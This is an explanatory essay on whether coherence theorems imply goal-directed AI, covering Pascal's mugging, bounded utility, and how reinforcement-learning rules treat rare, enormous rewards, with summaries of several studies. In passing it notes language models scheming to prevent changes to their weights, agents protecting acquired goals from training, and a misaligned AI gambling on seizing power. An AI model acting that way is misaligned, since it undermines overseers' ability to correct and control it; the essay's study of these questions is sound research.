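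*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez's reply to Shah, accepts the logic of the objection but argues that what matters is whether modelling a system as an expected-utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. It is usually easier to predict a chess program by asking what you would do if you wanted to win than by working through its code. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot as well as a much longer one that models the whole universe and finds the action with the greatest utility. Fernandez concludes that the chess program is goal-directed and the robot isn't.

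Shah responded that people without technical knowledge often predict their laptops best by attributing goals to them, which is no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. Another reader pointed out that checking whether the model fits would require working out how the system behaves, and one could then look directly for any worrying behaviour. The second difficulty is serious in cases like the mugging. A model of a shopping agent that assumes it maximizes expected savings may predict nearly all its purchases. But a model that adds "and ignores strangers who claim magic powers" predicts the same purchases and is only a few words longer, so we can't tell from the purchases which model to use when such a stranger arrives.

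Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that Shah had misread the claim. She interpreted Yudkowsky as saying that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. She thinks powerful systems will need goals, because they will have to make sophisticated long-term plans. But she agreed with Shah that the model is vacuous without further constraints, and the kind of learning agent she studies doesn't naturally look like an expected-utility maximizer.

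Defenders of the argument also appeal to training. If developers score a system by later outcomes, training will penalize strategies that go in circles, even if those strategies maximize some strange utility function over histories. This is a good reply, and Shah accepts that there are such reasons to expect goal-directed systems. But it is a claim about what training rewards rather than a consequence of the theorems, and its strength depends on which situations come up in training.

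### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Defenders of the argument often cite several results as such theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

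Completeness is the crucial axiom here. An agent might prefer neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album to the other. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still prefers neither after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

Such an agent can lose money. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar, and someone offers the album for both. It has no preference, so it may accept. Someone then offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. Again it has no preference, so it may accept, which would leave it a dollar poorer than when it started.

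But the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would then refuse the egg alone. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what trades are coming, this policy never requires it to act against a preference, and it blocks every money pump of this kind. The standard money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they give little reason to expect those axioms to hold either.

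Shah replied that Thornley was objecting to wording. He argued that a theorem of the required kind exists if one assumes the agent has complete, transitive preferences, and that people who describe theorems in ordinary English always leave out some assumptions. He agreed that completeness is doubtful, and thought he had made the same point in 2018 by denying that an intelligent system must have preferences at all. Other critics regarded completeness as reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. One commenter suggested a system trained to recognize unfamiliar situations and do nothing in them. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed for his purpose of modeling how a system behaves, though he doesn't defend this at length.

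Thornley's argument shows that a system can avoid exploitation without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. It also describes one way to be safe from the mugger. An agent could have a preferential gap between keeping five dollars and any tiny chance of preventing a vast number of deaths. If the gap is wide enough, the agent still has no preference between the two options when the mugger raises the number of lives, so it can keep its five dollars every time without being exploited. The system that does nothing in unfamiliar situations would behave like this.

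### How strongly capable systems are pushed towards coherence

Bales's case against the other premises begins with continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest is what he calls quasi-exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would always take B for certain over any risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. Each penny buys a lower risk of C, so the agent has no guaranteed loss, though the payments look foolish.

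Among the usual violations of the axioms, this is the closest to Pascal's wager. Bales thinks a capable system might well choose this way. A system that counted suffering in proportion to the number of people affected, for example, might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. He doubts this would make it easy to exploit. If someone offered it infinite value for £100, it would have to compare giving the money to a possible liar with other ways of using £100 to pursue infinite value, and one of those would probably be better.

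In the finite mugging, Bostrom's Pascal satisfies continuity, because for any particular prize he would keep his wallet if the probability were low enough. He violates none of the other axioms either, so the usual money pumps do not work against him. Making an agent fully coherent would therefore leave it just as willing to pay the mugger.

Bales asks whether capable systems will avoid exploitation, and weighs the benefits of satisfying the axioms against the effort required. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods it wants. Real exploitation usually works by other means, such as fraud or force, which the axioms don't protect against. Satisfying the axioms exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail, and the effort could go into something more useful, like understanding the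 stock market. Institutions can succeed without satisfying them. Companies decide by majority vote, even though the majority on a three-member board can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X when every member's preferences are transitive.

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically entail any behaviour but argues that it changes which behaviour is likely. An agent whose preferences conflict has an incentive to reform them, its makers have an incentive to produce a more coherent one, and coherent competitors have an advantage over it. These pressures depend on conflict inside the system, which an outsider might not see. In her example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades it to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 for something much like the original membership.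 The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence, but if it prefers money to nothing and weighs the same things differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

She also thinks that reform would usually make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not affect some systems at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits the arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. The gradient bandit has two numbers that determine how often it presses each button, and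 it is unclear what it would mean for them to conflict.

Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* questions whether the pressure on capable systems leads to only one kind of mind. She uses "VNM-agent" for an entity with a fixed utility function that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Humans sometimes act like one, and so do language models, as when they scheme to prevent changes to their weights. She asks whether this shows what all smart minds converge on or only that both have taken a piece of mathematics as a role model. She guesses that several simple models of a mind could each reinforce themselves for a time.

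One of Salamon's possible examples is an economy, which can violate independence yet become more powerful over time. Suppose two people with $100 each decide whether a town builds a park or a library by spending money on the option they prefer. With no risk of flooding, they are evenly matched. Now add a 50% chance of a flood. The person who fears it spends $80 on insurance that pays out only if the flood comes. If it doesn't come, that person has $20 left, and the other person, who still has $100, gets the library. The possibility of a flood has changed what the town chooses if no flood comes, which violates independence. Salamon is tentative about the example because she knows of no theory of how an economy protects itself from invaders and thieves, though she adds that there is no such theory for the VNM-agent either.

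The case that capable systems become coherent is therefore much weaker than a theorem, and it supports only a plausible tendency. Suppose that tendency did produce a fully coherent system.

### Full coherence requires bounded utility

Bales's axioms cover gambles with finitely many outcomes. Someone who values every life equally can satisfy them all, even though their utility has no upper limit. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which derive an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded.

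Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows the conflict with a short proof. Suppose an agent values all lives equally, and let the nth prize save 3^n lives. The agent then prefers a coin flip between the next prize and nothing to the present prize for certain, since half of 3^(n+1) is 1.5 times 3^n. Consider a gamble that gives the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Suppose the agent improves every prize in it by swapping the prize for a coin flip between nothing and the next one. The new gamble gives nothing with probability 1/2, the second prize with probability 1/4, and so on, which is the old gamble with the first prize removed. The agent has improved every prize and ended up with a worse gamble.

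Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs's *Infinite Prospects* (2021) shows that agents with such preferences choose dominated strategies and give up value to avoid information. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for Christiano's gamble, which is worth infinitely many lives in expectation. If it opens the ticket and finds that it has won 27 lives, it will give up those lives and one more for an equivalent unopened ticket. The same holds for any prize it might find. It can therefore predict that opening the ticket will leave it with an equivalent ticket and one life fewer, so it would give up something to avoid opening it.

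Full coherence thus rules out the agents in de Blanc's divergence theorem, because their utility functions are unbounded. But we should expect trained agents to have bounded utility only to the extent that we expect them to be coherent about infinite gambles, which no finite training run contains. The axioms also don't specify how high the bound must be, so a fully coherent agent can still have one too high to protect it from the mugger.

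A low bound on utility creates its own problem. Suppose an agent cares about the number N of people alive according to the utility function 1 − e^(−N/N₀), where N₀ is ten billion, and the population is a trillion. Utility is already so close to its limit that the death of half the population would lower it by only about 2 × 10^-22, while the death of everyone would lower it by almost 1. This agent would sacrifice 500 billion people to remove a 10^-20 chance of extinction, although the expected loss from that chance is only a hundred-millionth of a life. A villain who could convince it that sacrificing those people would remove such a risk would not need to promise astronomical payoffs.

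### Avoiding losses without a fixed utility function

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed an "unlosing agent" that starts with incomplete and even cyclic preferences and follows one extra rule, which is not to lose pointlessly. In the taxi example, it might ride from San Francisco to Oakland and on to San Jose, notice that the next ride would take it back to San Francisco, and stay in San Jose. The city it ends up in depends on where it started, but Armstrong thinks a utility function designed in advance would be just as arbitrary. The more choices the agent has faced, the more its preferences resemble a utility function. One that had faced every possible choice between gambles would be an expected-utility maximizer.

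Until then, the agent has some freedom in how it responds to the mugger. Armstrong reasons that an agent facing 3^^^^3 independent muggings should pay every time, because over that many cases its average result would approach the expected value. An agent that expects only a few thousand muggings can refuse them all. With a credence of 10^-20, the chance that even one of a thousand independent muggers is telling the truth is 10^-17, so the agent will almost certainly lose nothing by refusing.

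Readers objected to both parts of this. Nobody can hand over five dollars 3^^^^3 times. The cases are also unlikely to be independent, because they all depend on whether muggers have magic powers, and repeating the choice doesn't average out that uncertainty. Another reader argued that an agent whose utility function depends on the circumstances can violate the independence axiom. That is true, but it is a problem only if somebody actually puts the agent through the sequence of choices that exposes the violation. Armstrong's proposal relies on this difference between being exploitable in principle and being exploited.

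### Training exploits only some incoherence

For a trained network, that gap is large. Developers push for competence during training, and Bales notes that we might therefore expect a system to approximate expected-utility maximization in situations similar to its training. If no stranger claiming to run the universe appears in training, two policies that differ only in how they answer such a stranger receive the same rewards, so the rewards do not directly favor either one. If the network later meets such a stranger, its answer will be a side effect of what it learned from other cases.

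Someone could exploit the agent that ignores probabilities below one in a trillion by repeatedly offering it a cent to accept a 10^-13 risk of death. Over ten trillion offers, the agent would earn $100 billion and have a 63% chance of dying. Accepting them all would clearly be a mistake, but at one offer a second it would take more than 300,000 years. Training on ordinary tasks would hardly ever penalize the agent for ignoring such small probabilities, and doing so might save computation.

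Any muggings that appear in training would probably make an agent less likely to pay. If an agent that handles email gets a low score whenever it pays a fraudster, it will learn to refuse, and it may come to treat larger promises as evidence of fraud. This doesn't make it incoherent, since a coherent agent can also believe that people who promise a great deal are especially likely to be lying. But the training acts on the agent's responses to the frauds it meets, and doesn't require it to have a view about expected utility summed over all computable worlds.

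### What competence does require

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that competence requires something narrower than expected-utility maximization. It considers an agent in a fully observable environment with finitely many states. The agent must succeed at a wide range of goals, each a sequence of things to achieve, nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can consult the agent's policy can then recover approximate probabilities for what each action leads to. The approximation improves as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to optimal performance.

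The method is to offer the agent a choice between bets. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and someone wants to know how often. They give the agent the goal of pulling the lever 100 times and correctly betting, before it starts, whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. The agent's first action reveals its bet. If it switches from "more" to "at most" as k rises past about 30, the door opens on about 30% of pulls. The agent could not choose well across all values of k unless its policy contained this information somewhere.

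The result doesn't hold for agents that are competent only at immediate, one-step goals. Where it does hold, it concerns information contained in the policy, which need not take the form of an explicit table of probabilities or a search through plans. The goals are given to the agent, so the theorem doesn't show whether the agent has utilities of its own.

It also reveals little about how agents treat improbable events. If the door opened on average once in 10^20 pulls, a competent agent would bet that it would stay shut in any task of fewer than about 7 × 10^19 pulls. In those tasks, an agent that gives an opening a probability of 10^-20 succeeds exactly as often as one that gives it 0. Competence requires an agent to get right only the probabilities that its tasks test, and those tasks don't test its credence in the mugger's magic powers.

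## How learning from sampled returns treats rare, enormous rewards

Reinforcement learning tests an agent only on episodes (complete runs of a task) that occur. An event with a probability of 10^-20 per episode will almost certainly never occur in training, since even a trillion episodes would give it only a one in a hundred million chance of occurring. An event with a probability of one in a million may well occur, and if it brings an enormous reward, its effect depends on the rule that uses rewards to update the agent.

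### Two rules for learning from reward

Textbooks usually write the objective of reinforcement learning as J = E[R], where R is the return, the total reward of one episode, and E is the average over everything that could happen while the agent follows its policy. J is an expected utility with reward in place of utility, and it weights every outcome by its probability, however small. But nobody knows the probabilities in a real environment, so the learner has to estimate J, or the direction in which J rises, from sampled returns.

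Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. For episodes with a single action, J is the sum over actions of the policy's probability π(a) times the average return from a. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is itself an average over the actions the policy takes. A learner can therefore estimate it from N episodes:

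∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ Rᵢ × ∇ log π(aᵢ)

The last factor is the change in the network's weights that makes the action taken in episode i more likely. Each episode pushes the policy towards the action taken, in proportion to the return. The two-button gradient bandit follows the same rule but first subtracts the running average from the reward, which reduces noise without changing the average update.

Q-learning instead keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, it updates the estimate:

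Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates.

In both formulas, an outcome's probability matters only through how often the outcome turns up.

### A prize that comes once in a million tries

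Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 10^9 with a probability of one in a million and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays 1,000 on average. An explicit expected-utility maximizer that knew the odds, and whose utility equaled the reward, would gamble every time.

An agent that tries the gamble 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never winning, in which case its estimate of the gamble's value is exactly 0. In the other 10% of runs it wins at least once, and its estimate is at least 10,000, or ten times the true value of 1,000. The estimates average 1,000 over all runs, but no single run produces an estimate near that. Estimating the value to within about 10% would take some 100 million tries, enough for about a hundred wins.

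A Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 faces the choice and picks at random on one step in ten, so it tries the gamble on 5% of steps while it prefers the sure reward. Nothing follows each choice, so the update uses only the reward. The estimate for the sure reward settles at 1, and the estimate for the gamble stays at 0 until a win, which comes on average once in 20 million steps. A win lifts the gamble's estimate to 10^8, and the agent switches to gambling. Each gamble that pays nothing then cuts the estimate by 10%, so after about 175 of them it falls below 1 and the agent returns to the sure reward. The chance of another win during those 175 tries is less than one in 5,000. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, which is the better option, on fewer than one in 100,000 steps, even though its estimate, averaged over all its gambles, equals the gamble's expected value.

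A step size that shrinks with experience changes what happens after the first win. If the agent weights all its tries equally and first wins on try 100,000, its estimate becomes 10,000 and would stay above 1 until try one billion even without another win. By then it would have won about a thousand more times. The agent learns the right answer, but only because it was lucky enough to win once.

The policy gradient errs differently, because its sampled estimate is unbiased but almost always points the wrong way. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number h and gambles with probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which is 50% at h = 0. The true gradient there is about 250, which strongly favours gambling. But a losing gamble has a return of 0 and contributes nothing, while each sure reward contributes −0.5, so a batch without a win has an average gradient of −0.25. A win contributes 5 × 10^8 and comes once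 in two million episodes, which adds 250 on average.

The errors also compound, because the policy determines what the learner samples. With a step size of 0.1 and an update after every episode, the chance of gambling falls to about one in 100,000 after a million episodes. By then the agent has gambled only about 125 times and has had about a one in 8,000 chance of seeing the prize. If it wins early on, h jumps by tens of millions and the agent gambles from then on. It would keep gambling even if someone removed the prize, because a blank has a return of 0 and leaves h unchanged.

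In an online discussion of the mugging, one reader expected ordinary reinforcement learning to cope well, since agents that don't investigate extraordinary claims will suffer for it and learn. Another raised a related problem, asking whether such agents would also learn to pick up pennies in front of steamrollers, collecting small gains at the risk of a rare, enormous loss. They would, for a while. If an action earns 1 each time but carries a one-in-a-million risk of losing 10^9, its true value is −999, yet about 90% of agents that take it 100,000 times will have seen only profit. These agents keep taking the action, so they will eventually incur the loss, whereas an agent that has given up on a rare prize stops looking for it.

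### What practice does to very large rewards

Most theoretical analyses exclude rare, enormous rewards by assuming that rewards have a fixed range or only mild noise, as Zhuang and Sui (2021) note in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. For heavier tails, they replace the plain average with estimators that resist outliers. One of these counts a reward as zero if it exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of tries, so that very large rewards are ignored until there is enough data to judge them. With their formula and a 1% tolerance for error, the threshold for the billion-point gamble doesn't reach 10^9 until about 4.6 million tries, when the agent should have won four or five times.

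Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the related problem of predicting returns when rewards have infinite variance. In their simulation with 64 states, the ordinary method's error did not vanish and sometimes grew, because single outliers repeatedly distorted the estimates. Discarding any update above a slowly rising threshold fixed this but introduced a bias that shrinks with time. Both papers assume that the true average reward is finite, so neither guarantee extends to de Blanc's divergent sums, which have no average to converge to.

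The DQN, a deep reinforcement learning agent that learned to play dozens of Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, which clipping turns into 1. The agent then maximizes how often it scores rather than how much. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games. In the example, clipping reduces the gamble's value from 1,000 to one millionth, so the agent would learn to take the sure reward even with unlimited experience.

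Where reward sizes matter, clipping does harm. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the case of a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100, which become indistinguishable. The alternative it adopts compresses values with the function

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where ε is a small constant. With ε at 0, the prize shrinks to about 31,600, the gamble has an average compressed value of 0.03, and the sure reward, at 0.41, wins. With ε at 0.01, the prize becomes about 10 million and the gamble wins easily. A constant that looks like a technical detail thus decides whether the agent is to value a rare jackpot. The function also has no ceiling in either case, so a large enough prize would always tip the balance if the agent sampled it often enough.

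Normalization limits how much a single event can affect learning without changing what the agent is supposed to maximize. Van Hasselt and colleagues' method, Pop-Art, subtracts a running mean from each learning target and divides by a running standard deviation, updating both before the network learns from the target. They prove that if each new target has a weight of 10^-4 in those statistics, every normalized target stays between −100 and 100. A first win of 10^9 after a long run of zero rewards becomes just under 100, and so would a win of 10^30. But ordinary rewards then become hard to tell apart, because right after the win a reward of 1 differs from a reward of 0 by one ten-millionth on the new scale. The scale takes about 320,000 further updates to come back down.

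Gradient clipping caps the size of the weight update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it, along with reward normalization, among the usual components. If the cap is 0.5 in the policy-gradient example, a win changes the weights no more than a sure reward does, and the combined effect of the sure rewards is a million times that of the wins. Clipping therefore biases the estimator, and neglect of the rare reward becomes the expected outcome as well as the typical one.

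PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, adds a different kind of limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a sample stops counting in favour of further change once the probability of its action has grown by a set fraction, often between 10% and 30%. If the limit is 20% and the policy gambles half the time, a win favours raising the chance of gambling from 50% to 60% but no further. The next batch of episodes will almost certainly contain no win and will push the chance back down.

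Practitioners keep limiting extreme rewards because this helps stabilize training, and protection against jackpots is a by-product. In robot-control tasks, *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) found that capping a penalty for speed reduced the influence of rare high-speed moments on the value estimates and restored much of the performance where the uncapped reward had failed.

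If no reward exceeds Rmax in size, the discounted return can't exceed Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + … = Rmax/(1 − γ). With rewards clipped to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 100. An event with a probability of 10^-20 then contributes at most 10^-18 to the expected return, compared with 1 for a single ordinary reward. The bound is therefore low relative to everyday stakes, which protection from a mugging requires. Discounting without clipping gives no such protection, because a reward of 10^9 received immediately keeps its full value.

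The rewards used to train language models can be bounded in a similar way. If a program scores each answer 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is wrong, no episode can bring an enormous return. A correct answer to a question about 10^30 lives earns the same 1 as a correct answer to a question about apples. This bounds the training signal, but the trained model may come to care about something else.

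### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not try to get reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. On his account, reward mainly strengthens whatever computation led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The computations active then probably concern trash, so the reward strengthens trash-handling. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, its training has given it no motivation to do so.

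Critics of Turner's argument usually cite theorems that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that those theorems assume the agent tries everything, but an agent that did would soon destroy itself, and a person whose brain learns from reward doesn't try every drug. He later restricted his claim to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. He also conceded that agents that value reward for its own sake are possible, since some people seem close to doing so.

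Paul Christiano agreed that policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but he expected the conclusion to fail for capable systems. He argued that a policy that understands its situation and selects whatever it predicts will bring reward should outperform one that tries to complete the task when the two behave differently in training, so gradient descent should favour it over time. He thought an agent would learn to "complete the task" instead only if the reward matched task completion almost perfectly. Another commenter answered that the match might be good enough in early examples for an agent to acquire the goal of completing tasks, and that an agent aware of its training might then protect that goal. The commenter preferred to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

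Much of the remaining discussion was about novelty and wording, and one of the researchers behind *Risks from Learned Optimization* said the paper had already made the basic point. A more substantive question concerned Q-learning, in which a network predicts the reward for each action and the agent picks the action with the largest prediction. Such an agent does pursue predicted reward in a plain sense, but in the worked example it stores one number per action, with no separate odds and payoff that a mugger's claim could change. A system designed to search through possible futures for reward has more of the parts that a mugging needs.

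Turner's side has the better case about present training because the update rules don't require a policy to represent reward, but Christiano's argument becomes stronger as systems come to understand how developers score them. A reward-seeker that knew its reward never exceeded 1 would have little reason to accept a mugger's offer of 10^30 of anything, unless it believed the mugger could change the reward itself. An agent that had come to value clean streets would have no such limit built in, because a cap of 1 per can during training doesn't determine how much it values a trillion clean streets.

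### From small payoffs in training to huge stated ones

The sampling argument is sound for an agent that learns about gambles only by taking them. But a language model can also read the odds and the prize, so it can answer a question about a one-in-a-million chance of 10^9 without ever having won 10^9, just as it can work out a sum it has never seen before.

Sampled returns can't distinguish between rules that differ only outside the training problems. A model trained on bets with prizes under $100 might learn to multiply every prize by its probability, in which case it would pay a Pascal's mugger, or it might learn to ignore the tiniest probabilities. How it treats huge payoffs depends on how it generalizes from the smaller bets.

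Some models use something like the multiplying rule. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, attribute the greater consistency of recent models to their more frequent use of expected value as a decision procedure. The researchers tested only gambles with even odds, however, and list very small chances of extreme payoffs as a case still to be studied.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a model that learns caution over small sums stays cautious when the stakes are astronomical. The study was motivated by the idea that a misaligned but cautious AI might prefer a modest payment from humans to a gamble on seizing power. Its target was an agent with the utility function −e^(−0.01x) for a gain of x dollars, which values a coin flip for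 $100 at about $38.

The language model Qwen3-8B initially chose the safe option in only about 2% of the astronomical cases. The researchers then trained it on choices with prizes of at most $100. Training on worked answers raised the rate to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the network's internal activations raised it to 39%. The learned caution partly carried over across 98 orders of magnitude. The researchers had to tell the models to read the sums as vast quantities of resources, because the models otherwise tended to object that such sums made no sense.

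None of this training used sampled returns from gambles, and the experiment didn't test tiny probabilities. But it does show that what a network learns from small stakes can govern its choices at stakes outside its training, a possibility the sampling argument leaves out. The direction of the effect depends on what the network learned.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that models trained on examples may learn something narrower than a utility function. The researchers used open-ended situations, without menus of numerical odds, to train models to behave as if they had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose as intended in 90% and 95% of cases when the format of the decision changed, against 46% to 57% for models trained on examples in the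 original format. On two Gemma models, the example-trained versions did as well or better. Without a menu of options, example-trained models often reused the template of their training answers and put the whole budget on the gamble. After character training, the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every item near the point of indifference.

Even if an agent generalized this utility function perfectly, it would be protected only from muggers who promise it money. A mugger who threatened its savings could still take all the cash it carried. The function has an upper bound, so the agent would refuse to pay $5 for any prize, however large, unless the chance of winning was at least 4.9%. But the function has no lower bound. Losing $10,000 has a utility of about −3 × 10^43, so the agent would pay $5 to remove a 10^-20 chance of that loss.

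## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents that meet rare outcomes

If agents learn only from the returns they sample, they should neglect what they rarely encounter in training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this prediction in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a small artificial world where they could set exactly how rarely an agent tried the right action.

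### A tool the agent rarely tries

Their agent plays text puzzles in which obstacles block the way out of a room and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. Normally the key is the right tool and works on 80% of tries. In a few games (5% in the main case), the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key produces the message "nothing" in both kinds of game. The agent earns 1 if it leaves within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

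After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k), which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the hammer wins if the lock has changed, and the key wins 80% of the time if it hasn't. The hammer is the better choice once the probability of a changed lock passes 44%, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch.

The researchers wrote all the pretraining text themselves so that they would know what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. For each model, they generated 9 million games by a scripted player that switched tools with the probability the formula gives, then trained a small language model of 10.7 million weights on these games from scratch. It chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly like the scripted player. Reinforcement learning changed these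 figures to 10% and 77%, so the model moved towards the choice with the higher expected reward in both cases. An explicit calculation would favour the same choices, but the researchers did not look inside the models to see whether they made one.

To make the switch rare, they mixed in games by a second player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to help. Depending on the mixture, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions in the text that followed two failures were switches. They did 210 runs, covering seven levels of rarity with ten pretrained models and three training set-ups at each. The model learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some of them in only 19.

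None of the 90 runs at the three rarest levels, 1 in 232 or rarer, learned the switch. Training in these runs kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and this reduced the small probability that the model had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO, an algorithm that has it attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts in the group. If all of them succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that group. A run's success depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt could be expected to win with the hammer, which the researchers could estimate in advance. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with about 80. Splitting the same number of attempts into fewer, larger groups therefore made learning the switch less likely. In one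 comparison, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

The count also implies that whether an action is too rare to learn depends on the amount of training. At the 1-in-232 level, the researchers gave 20 runs four or eight times as much training, and 15 learned the switch, compared with a predicted 15.1. They estimate that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original amount of training for half the runs to learn it.

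In a successful run, the model learned a general habit rather than a fact about one chest. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. This is a small-scale case of learned behaviour extending to situations that were not sampled in training.

The models had at most 85 million weights, and the researchers tested only one family of algorithms. They could not repeat the experiment on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-weight language model, because it did not play whole games reliably enough. Also, the rare event in these games was the agent's action. A model that tried the hammer after two failures had a better than even chance of winning, and winning earned an ordinary reward of 1.

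### Giving rare successes more weight

A different training objective can make an agent learn more from the rare successes it does see. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method, TailRL, that treats every level of reward as a threshold to pass. For rewards between 0 and 1, it maximizes

J = ∫₀¹ log P(reward > τ) dτ

where τ is the threshold. Without the logarithm, this would be the ordinary average reward. The logarithm divides the push towards each threshold by the probability of passing it, so rarely reached levels count for more. In practice, the method estimates this from a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets 16 times the weight that ordinary training would give it. If eight succeed, each gets twice the ordinary weight.

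Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained language models to find their way through mazes written as text. An attempt earned full reward only for a shortest path to the goal and partial credit for ending nearby. By varying the amount of pretraining, they produced starting models that found a shortest path on between about 1% and 0.01% of attempts. At the low end, the standard methods, GRPO and its close relative RLOO, did not learn reliably, while TailRL did. TailRL's advantage shrank when the starting model succeeded more often.

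The clearest contrast came from a task in which a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrote computer programs to make them faster. A program that gave wrong outputs received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speed-up, so returning the original program received 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Over three runs each, GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, and their average reward settled just below 1. TailRL reached an average of 2.92, although more of its programs failed. The best of 1,024 attempts per program ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original with TailRL, compared with 0.98 times with GRPO and 0.96 times with RLOO.

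TailRL achieved nearly three times the average reward of the standard methods, even though those methods are meant to maximize average reward and TailRL has a different objective. The standard methods' neglect of rare rewards therefore came from how they learn rather than from the goal of a high average.

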